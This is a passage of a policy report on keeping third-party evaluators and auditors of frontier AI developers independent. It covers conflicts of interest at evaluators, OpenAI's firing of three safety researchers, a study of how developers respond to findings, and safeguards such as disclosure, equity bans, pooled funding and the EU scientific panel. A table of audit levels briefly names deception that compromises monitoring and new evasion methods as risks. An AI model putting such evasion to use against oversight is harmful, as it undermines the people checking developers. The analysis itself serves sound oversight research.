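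It is unclear which way such a stake would bias an assessor. Anthropic would gain if its rival looked unsafe, so Goodfire might be too hard on OpenAI to please its investor. But the FDA advisers with ties to a competitor leaned towards the drug under review, so a rival's stake does not necessarily make an assessor harsher. Medical bodies treat ties to rivals more strictly than AEF-1 does. The two main American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

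Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI looks like the bigger problem. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire evidently values its freedom, but OpenAI could make another offer. Goodfire's findings will also go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. It may be very useful, but the public should not count Goodfire as a fourth independent opinion.

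AEF-1 does not require an evaluator to disclose whether its donors own stakes in AI companies. Much of the evaluators' funding comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some of the movement's donors also invested in AI developers. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if Shell and BP were assessed by evaluators called "Cleaner Futures", funded through a charity that got its money from the two companies' investors.

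The comparison is effective, but it leaves out what the donors want. Charities that worry about AI catastrophes may prefer evaluators that find dangers, so any bias could make reports harsher rather than milder. For a donor's investment to affect a finding, the donor would also have to care about it, make that known to the charity, and have the charity pass the hint on to the evaluator. Any of these steps can fail. Bak-Coleman maps connections but does not show that any of them changed a report. Bak-Coleman expects some readers to reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions because the public has to decide whether to trust it.

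Existing policies address staff more than donors. Apollo Research, for example, bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest, but this rule doesn't cover donors, who may own far more shares. Evaluators could easily publish large donors' holdings in AI companies if the donors agreed, and readers could then judge any conflicts of interest for themselves.

**Future access as leverage.** An evaluator may write a lenient report because it wants to be invited back. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address this, and that seems right, since a form cannot reveal what an evaluator hopes for. This is also the most serious of the five objections because every evaluator needs future access, while only some have former OpenAI staff or awkward donors.

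The current agreements make the incentive unusually strong. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they will presumably settle the details at about the time Transluce is finishing its report. METR also has only a preliminary agreement for its second assessment. Even without any threat, both organisations can see that their reports could affect these later assessments.

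Publicity gives evaluators some protection. Transluce has promised to report which access it requested, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI dropped Transluce after a critical report, many people would notice, and that could harm the company more than the report itself. Publicity works best when the evaluator is well known and the exclusion is dramatic. It would do little to stop OpenAI from offering a critic a slightly narrower pilot next time.

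Random assignment of auditors removed this kind of leverage in Gujarat. No frontier developer has agreed to a similar arrangement, and few evaluators have the skills for the work.

The five objections show that AEF-1 is weaker than ordinary conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science, but none shows that a company has captured an evaluator. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that a developer had sought a milder report and got one. Bak-Coleman points out that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and that around a third are to its authors' own work, so the gaps may come from inexperience with a field that dealt with these problems decades ago.

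### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Von Arx told NPR that such people "help you find your blind spots". An argument in October 2026 over contacts with METR suggested that those conversations could be risky.

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

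The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts are partly compatible. An employee can break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something true and important, and a company can punish the employee for the breach rather than for what was disclosed. Outsiders have no good basis for calling the dismissals retaliation, or for ruling it out, without knowing what OpenAI's policies allowed staff to tell METR and whether the company treated similar breaches the same way when the information was harmless or flattering.

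Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is right. Someone who hears that three colleagues lost their jobs, partly over how one of them dealt with METR, could decide that talking to an evaluator is not worth the risk, even without believing the worst about OpenAI.

The November terms have mixed effects on this fear. A list of approved employees protects the people on it, because nobody can reasonably accuse them of a breach for answering Apollo's questions. Everyone else is worse off than they would be under a rule that let any employee speak. If Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a serious conversation, the company may learn who wanted to talk, and the people with the most awkward information are probably the least willing to be identified. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

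### What companies do with the findings

An evaluator can be fully independent and still have no effect. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers had acted on outside evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

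Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response by the company. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

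A company counted as responding to a finding only if it documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The 86% would therefore include faults that companies fixed quietly, so it is not the share of risks they ignored. A company might have good reason to keep quiet, since announcing how a safeguard failed can help people defeat it. It might also have found the problem itself first, replaced the model before the report came out, or decided that the evaluator was wrong.

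How much this matters depends on how often companies publicly credit outsiders for repairs. The researchers found a public response to 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings. If companies credit an outsider for every repair, they acted on only 14% of the findings. If they do so for one repair in four, they acted on about 100, or 56%. The researchers cannot tell from the study which is the case, and they limit their conclusion to the public evidence.

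Casper also signed the Forum's letter and has argued for stronger outside scrutiny, so a low response rate helps his case. But the counting rules are explicit, and a company that thinks the figure is unfair can easily raise it by publishing what it did.

The study is mildly encouraging about the evaluators, who published 211 adverse findings even though they depended on developers for much of their access. However, many of these findings may come from academics who tested publicly available models and who risk the least by publishing. Nobody can count the findings that evaluators softened or that non-disclosure agreements kept them from publishing.

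The 25 responses in the study were not made under a deadline like the one for answering the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations. Embedded evaluators could partly make up for the lack of a deadline, because with access to internal records they can see whether the company repaired a fault that it never discussed in public. Under Transluce's terms, though, the public would not learn of a repair to a model that OpenAI had not released.

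## Which safeguards are proposed for bodies that oversee advanced AI, and what supports each?

Most safeguards proposed for bodies that oversee AI come from older fields such as medicine and financial auditing. Experiments support some of them, while others rest on case histories or little more than common sense.

| Safeguard | Route to capture it addresses | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
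| Disclosure of interests | Hidden ties | Laboratory experiments with conflicting results | Cheap, but can make advice more biased |
| Equity bans and recusal | A personal stake in the result | Votes of FDA advisers | Lost expertise |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job, or loyalty to an old employer | Economic theory | Fewer people available |
| Pooled funding with assigned reviewers | Dependence on a client | One field experiment, as part of a package | Somebody has to run the pool |
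| Back-checks | False or softened findings | The same experiment | Paying twice for some of the work |
| Fixed terms and protected budgets | Dismissals and cuts | Case histories | Poor reviewers are harder to remove |
| Rights of access and publication | Withheld evidence and edited reports | Case histories | Risks to security and trade secrets |
| Duty to answer findings | Ignored reports | Practice in accident investigation | Staff time |
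| Dissenters and rival panels | Shared outlook | Very little | Scarce experts spread more thinly |

### The plan for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for AI. It proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims against confidential information. The auditors would judge the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models and makes decisions about safety. The plan defines four "AI Assurance Levels" because some audits go much deeper than others.

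| Level | How the auditors work | What they can miss | Independence rules | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Any intentional concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | For months, relying mainly on evidence they gather themselves | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs | Cooling-off periods, more than one source of revenue, disclosed terms of engagement | $1 million or more |
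| 3 | For years, with full information about the company's activities | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Stricter financial disclosure; somebody other than the developer pays | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | In several separately chosen teams, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Government probably takes part | Several million dollars a year |

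Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer, and level 2 in the near term for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. The rule against developers paying their auditors starts at a level that hardly anyone can deliver yet, so under the levels recommended for now, a developer could still choose and pay its own auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did. They recognize this weakness and called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

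Some of the people who wrote the plan work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business if developers adopted it. But the plan's independence rules would also restrict those organisations, so winning them work is not its only purpose.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is the cheapest and most common safeguard. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call its ubiquity the "one striking constant" in conflict-of-interest policies. For AI, the AEF-1 standard already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts, and critics of the UN panel want its members and donors to disclose theirs publicly. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and shareholdings.

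Disclosing a conflict of interest corrects a biased report only if readers estimate how much the conflict influenced the reviewer and discount the findings accordingly. The reviewer must also behave no worse after disclosing it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that neither condition is safe to assume.

Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which students guessed the value of jars of coins. The 147 participants were either estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, or advisers, who could examine it closely and then suggested a value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict of interest. The jars held $18.16 on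 average.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion by advisers | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess by estimators | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less, but the gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by only about $2.50, and that change was not statistically significant. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

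Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said, or because they felt less guilty once the estimators had been warned.

Participants in the coin experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,000. Each adviser kept the same partner throughout and so had some reputation to protect, but those with a conflict still exaggerated.

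*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports an exception when advisers can avoid conflicts of interest. Advisers in the study knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only a small corner. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure backfired as before, raising the average overestimate in their advice from 29 dots to 92.

The researchers then let new advisers turn down the payment scheme that created the conflict. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%. In a further experiment with university alumni, mandatory disclosure cut acceptance from 39% to 16%. Disclosure helped because it discouraged people from taking on a conflict they would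 have to disclose.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of encouraging results about disclosure in general. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The forensic experts who favoured whichever side had hired them mostly seemed sincere, and a reader would find that kind of bias much harder to discount.

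Competition among evaluators may not help much either. Based on another coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But an AI evaluator's client is often the developer, so competition may reward leniency.

For AI evaluators, the distinction between avoidable and unavoidable conflicts of interest probably matters most. Evaluators can sell shares or postpone job negotiations, and a disclosure requirement may lead some of them to do so. But no private evaluator can avoid needing the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. The experiments give little reason to expect that disclosing this dependence will make reports more accurate, though it can help a regulator decide whose work to check.

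### Equity bans and recusal

An auditor who owns $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 by publishing a damaging report that lowered their price by 5%, even if the developer made no threat and offered no reward. Disclosing the shares would not prevent that loss, but selling them beforehand would.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Other members of the team could hold equity if they disclose it. Brundage and colleagues would prefer to exclude everyone with such a stake, but many of the best-qualified people have worked for developers and still own shares.

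The rule is strictest for the lead auditor, who signs the conclusions. This makes sense if the lead can check everyone else's work, but it offers less protection when the lead has to rely on a specialist. For example, a biosecurity expert with shares in the developer might decide that a further test was unnecessary, and a lead auditor who is not a biologist might never think to ask for it. Brundage and colleagues consider the risk that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They answer that this could happen under any rules, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to ask harder questions, but not the expertise to know which ones to ask. Having a second specialist without shares in the developer repeat a sample of the work would address this more directly.

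Indirect holdings are harder to define. Many pension savers own a small piece of Microsoft or Google through an index fund, and a rule that excluded them would leave almost nobody eligible. Brundage and colleagues leave the exact limits to later work. They also note that former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

Recusal deprives an oversight body of less of a reviewer's work than a ban does, because the reviewer stands aside from one decision and keeps working on the rest. Evidence from FDA advisers' votes supports targeted rules of this kind more than broad exclusions.

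### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and developers. The rule addresses the lure of a future job. It also addresses old loyalties, since someone who left a developer last month may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues or find fault with systems they helped build.

The evidence is mostly theoretical, and in De Chiara and Schwarz's model a different rule works better. It lets regulators take industry jobs only after tough reports, which gives them a reason to be tough. But somebody has to judge which reports were tough enough, and that is much harder for a 100-page AI assessment than for a yes-or-no ruling.

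Brundage and colleagues accept that a long wait may be impractical in such a small field. They suggest that recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They also say auditors should explain and prominently disclose any such exception. A former employee could, for instance, help the team navigate the training records without judging whether the company is safe.

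The number of evaluators excluded also depends on how widely the rule applies. Suppose the field has 300 evaluators and 30 people a year join it from developers. A two-year rule against assessing any developer would exclude up to 60 people. If the rule covered only their former employer, and equal numbers came from each of four developers, it would exclude up to 15 people from each developer's audit.

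### Pooled funding and assigned reviewers

If a common fund pays auditors and a neutral body assigns them, a developer cannot reward a lenient auditor with more work. Brundage and colleagues list possible funding sources, including insurers, a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes settings. They don't choose among them because there is little evidence on how such arrangements perform.

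The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence for any safeguard in the table, but it supports only the whole package, so it is not evidence for paying auditors from a fund while developers still choose them.

The argument for having insurers pay auditors is that an insurer loses money if an auditor understates a risk it has covered. But an insurer has little reason to pay for a thorough search for catastrophes that its policy excludes or that would bankrupt it anyway. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits ordinary risks from using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

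A more modest rule would limit how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one client. In other fields, a share of 10% or 15% typically raises concern. An auditor with five equally large clients gets 20% of its revenue from each, and would need ten to reach 10%. There may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

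### Back-checks and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would set standards, accredit auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. It could inspect an audit by, for example, having a second auditor with the same access repeat it.

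The number of audits the body would have to repeat depends on the penalty. In the earlier example of the paid reviewer, lying was profitable unless at least 30% of false reports were detected. If a back-check catches 80% of false reports, the body would have to repeat about 38% of audits. If losing accreditation tripled the penalty, repeating about 13% would be enough.

Repeating a whole audit is expensive and gives more outsiders access to a developer's secrets. The second team also needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced by then. Repeating a sample of tests while the first audit is still under way would avoid much of this. Judgements about a company's safety culture are harder to check, because two honest auditors may disagree.

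The overseer could be captured by developers or by the auditors it accredits. Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of money and many board members from outside both industries. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls it. That would make a purge like the one of the US vaccine committee harder, though governments that disagree might also leave seats empty.

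### Licensed private verifiers

Some American proposals would give private reviewers a more official role. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Private bodies are attractive because they can pay more than government and change their methods faster.

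The main objection is that developers would shop around for a lenient verifier. Suppose five verifiers each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe developer, independently of one another. A developer that can quietly try all five has a 67% chance of finding one that passes it:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Verifiers would notice which of them won business, so the strict ones might also relax over time. Before the 2008 crisis, American banks could switch regulators, which created a similar pressure.

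Legal protection makes the problem worse by raising the value of a certificate. If a certificate saves a developer $50 million in expected lawsuits, the developer could spend almost that much to find someone who will grant it and still come out ahead. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad legal protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest where users knowingly misuse a model in ways that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented.

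Two proposed safeguards are standard contracts, so that developers cannot look for the verifier with the weakest terms, and an overseer that can withdraw accreditation. Both would help, but a developer could still look for a verifier that interprets the same terms generously. If each verifier independently had a 20% chance of granting a certificate, a developer that could approach five would have a 67% chance of getting one. Assigning one verifier at random would reduce that to 20%. A less drastic option would be to require developers to report every verifier they had approached. The public would then have reason to doubt a certificate granted after four other verifiers had refused.

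### Fixed terms, protected budgets and the EU panel

A reviewer whom the sponsor cannot dismiss or defund has less reason to soften a report. This protection is strongest when the term is long and not renewable, because the reviewer then has no reappointment to seek. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* similarly suggests that judges may be harder to capture than regulators because they serve for life. The drawback is that the same protection keeps incompetent reviewers in place.

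The European Union's scientific panel on AI has some of these protections. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair.

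The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their term, from working for a company that provides AI systems or models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interests, their own or those of close relatives, that people might reasonably see as compromising, and the public can read the declarations. The Commission must also consider conflicts of interest when it assigns members to a task.

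These rules are stricter than the UN panel's, which let members work for technology companies. But the regulation does not explicitly ban owning shares, and it sets no cooling-off period. A member who made a complete declaration could leave a developer the day before joining the panel and return the day after leaving it. An earlier draft required members to have no conflicts of interest, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from model providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The broader wording might have excluded a large share of the people who know how frontier models work.

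The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints its members for two years and decides whether to renew them. The regulation does not list unwelcome advice as a ground for dismissal, but a member who wants a second term still has a reason to avoid giving it. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the panel's secretariat. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they are unpaid when they investigate a model on the panel's own initiative.

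The voting rules are better designed. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if at least a third of its 60 members agree, so blocking a request would take 41 members. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a risk across the EU. An alert needs 31 votes, a majority of all members, so 30 members can block it by voting no or staying away, unless the panel's procedures treat silence as agreement. A few members sympathetic to a developer could therefore do far less damage than on a panel that requires near-unanimity.

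It is too early to judge the AI Act scientific panel by its work. It held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Access and publication

Most of the other safeguards help little if the developer can withhold the evidence or edit the report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see internal risk assessments and decision records, and to interview staff. They suggest protecting trade secrets by having auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, as advisers already do in some mergers.

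If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst and report accordingly, as they do in financial auditing. This would correct a weakness in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, under which the public learns very little from a refusal to confirm a statement. Auditors would also need to tell good reasons from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation for disputes over access.

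They also recommend "safe harbors", which would protect auditors from lawsuits over work done in good faith and according to accepted practice. The Post Office's warning that it would sue Second Sight's investigators shows why small firms might need this. Someone should still be liable when an auditor's mistake contributes to harm.

Developers have promised outsiders very few of these safeguards in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn mainly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All 12 scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

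Independent oversight inside the companies was also rare. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. External audit was somewhat more common. The Emirati company G42 promised a yearly audit and Anthropic a roughly yearly one, but Anthropic's covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI was one of the companies that scored zero for non-interference, yet its 2026 agreement with Apollo rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. Written commitments still matter because outsiders can hold a company to them, but companies can quietly withdraw them. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside tests of its safeguards, but by August its policy was only that it "may" show outside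 testers unredacted versions of what it publishes.

Many of the gaps would be easy to close. A company that matched the best of its peers on each point would score 75% on risk governance, compared with the median of 20%. Law may push companies in that direction. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risks (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own safety frameworks. The threat of fines makes the commitments in those frameworks more credible but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend making fewer of them.

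### A duty to answer

AI developers could be required to answer evaluators' findings, as the US transport secretary is required to answer the National Transportation Safety Board. This would take developers some staff time, but make it much easier to tell whether a finding was rejected or never read. It would also help explain why Casper and colleagues found so few public responses to outside evaluators.

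Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies respond to draft findings and including their responses in the audit record where appropriate. This gives a company a fair chance to correct mistakes in the draft, but a response written before publication cannot show whether the company later fixed the fault. A response could also reveal how to defeat a safeguard, so some might have to go to a regulator first.

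The EU has placed a duty to give reasons on the regulator instead of the companies. When the scientific panel submits a complete request for information, the AI Office has two weeks to process it and must give reasons if it refuses. The deadline for a qualified alert is the same, but if the AI Office decides to do nothing, the regulation requires it only to close the alert. Requiring reasons for that decision too would be a small change, and it would matter most when the panel had warned about a model that the Commission preferred to leave alone.

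### Dissenters and rival panels

An appointed dissenter argues against the view a panel is settling on. Kwak recommended "devil's advocates" inside agencies as a remedy for cultural capture, because people who share an outlook may never hear the case against it. Moss and Carpenter list the idea among ways to prevent capture, but describe research on prevention as still at an early stage. Panel members may also find it easy to dismiss a colleague who disagrees only because the role requires it.

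The value of a rival panel is disputed. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, two who work independently would both miss it only 9% of the time. But if both rely on the same misleading documents from the developer, the chance that both miss it stays close to 30%, and the public may be more confident because the two reports agree.

The proposals for AI, including the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, mostly rely on several reviewers who are free to disagree in public. At the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues call for several teams with no shared dependencies.

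Economists have argued that dividing oversight among several regulators makes collusion harder, since a company has to win over all of them. Moss and Carpenter qualify this with the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of a very complex industry may favour companies because they lack the expertise to do otherwise. Splitting a small group of experts among several bodies could then leave each body more dependent on the industry for information.

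### Too few experts, and access by consent

Almost every proposed safeguard either requires more experts or excludes some. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised safety evaluators employed only a few hundred people full-time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. AI developers are also the most obvious future employers for many of these people.

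Narrow rules on shareholding can exclude far fewer qualified people than broad ones. Suppose 300 people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and 120 of them own shares in one of four developers, 30 in each. A ban on holding shares in any developer would leave 180 eligible auditors. A ban on holding shares in the company under audit would leave 270 for each audit, and would exclude even fewer people if it applied only to lead auditors. The narrow rule would let people audit rivals of the company whose shares they own, which creates a different bias, but disclosure and a second reviewer could reduce it somewhat.

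A larger pool of assessors would help more in the long run. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the needed skills and could use the income. Many academics rely on companies for grants and jobs, so they are not necessarily disinterested. But a professor with a secure post has less to lose from offending OpenAI than a nonprofit that needs OpenAI's permission for its next report.

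Reviewers' need for the developer's permission to get access is the harder problem, because disclosure, equity bans and cooling-off periods do not address it. The developer loses this leverage only if an outside authority can require access. Brundage and colleagues discuss making audits a legal requirement. As a milder step, they recommend that governments demand audits from companies that sell them AI for uses such as health and defence. A developer with no government customers could ignore that demand.

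The European Commission can demand information from makers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself, or appoint members of the scientific panel to do so. In November 2026, according to Uuk, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Because the Commission chooses the evaluators, they do not need a developer's goodwill to be appointed again, though the Commission's goodwill may help.

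Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also submit to independent outside evaluation, but only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. The shortage of experts could therefore excuse a developer from the scrutiny that the law is meant to guarantee. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on the skills and independence that outside evaluators should have. A strict definition of "qualified" would keep out weak or compromised evaluators, but it would also make it easier for a developer to say that it had looked and found nobody.
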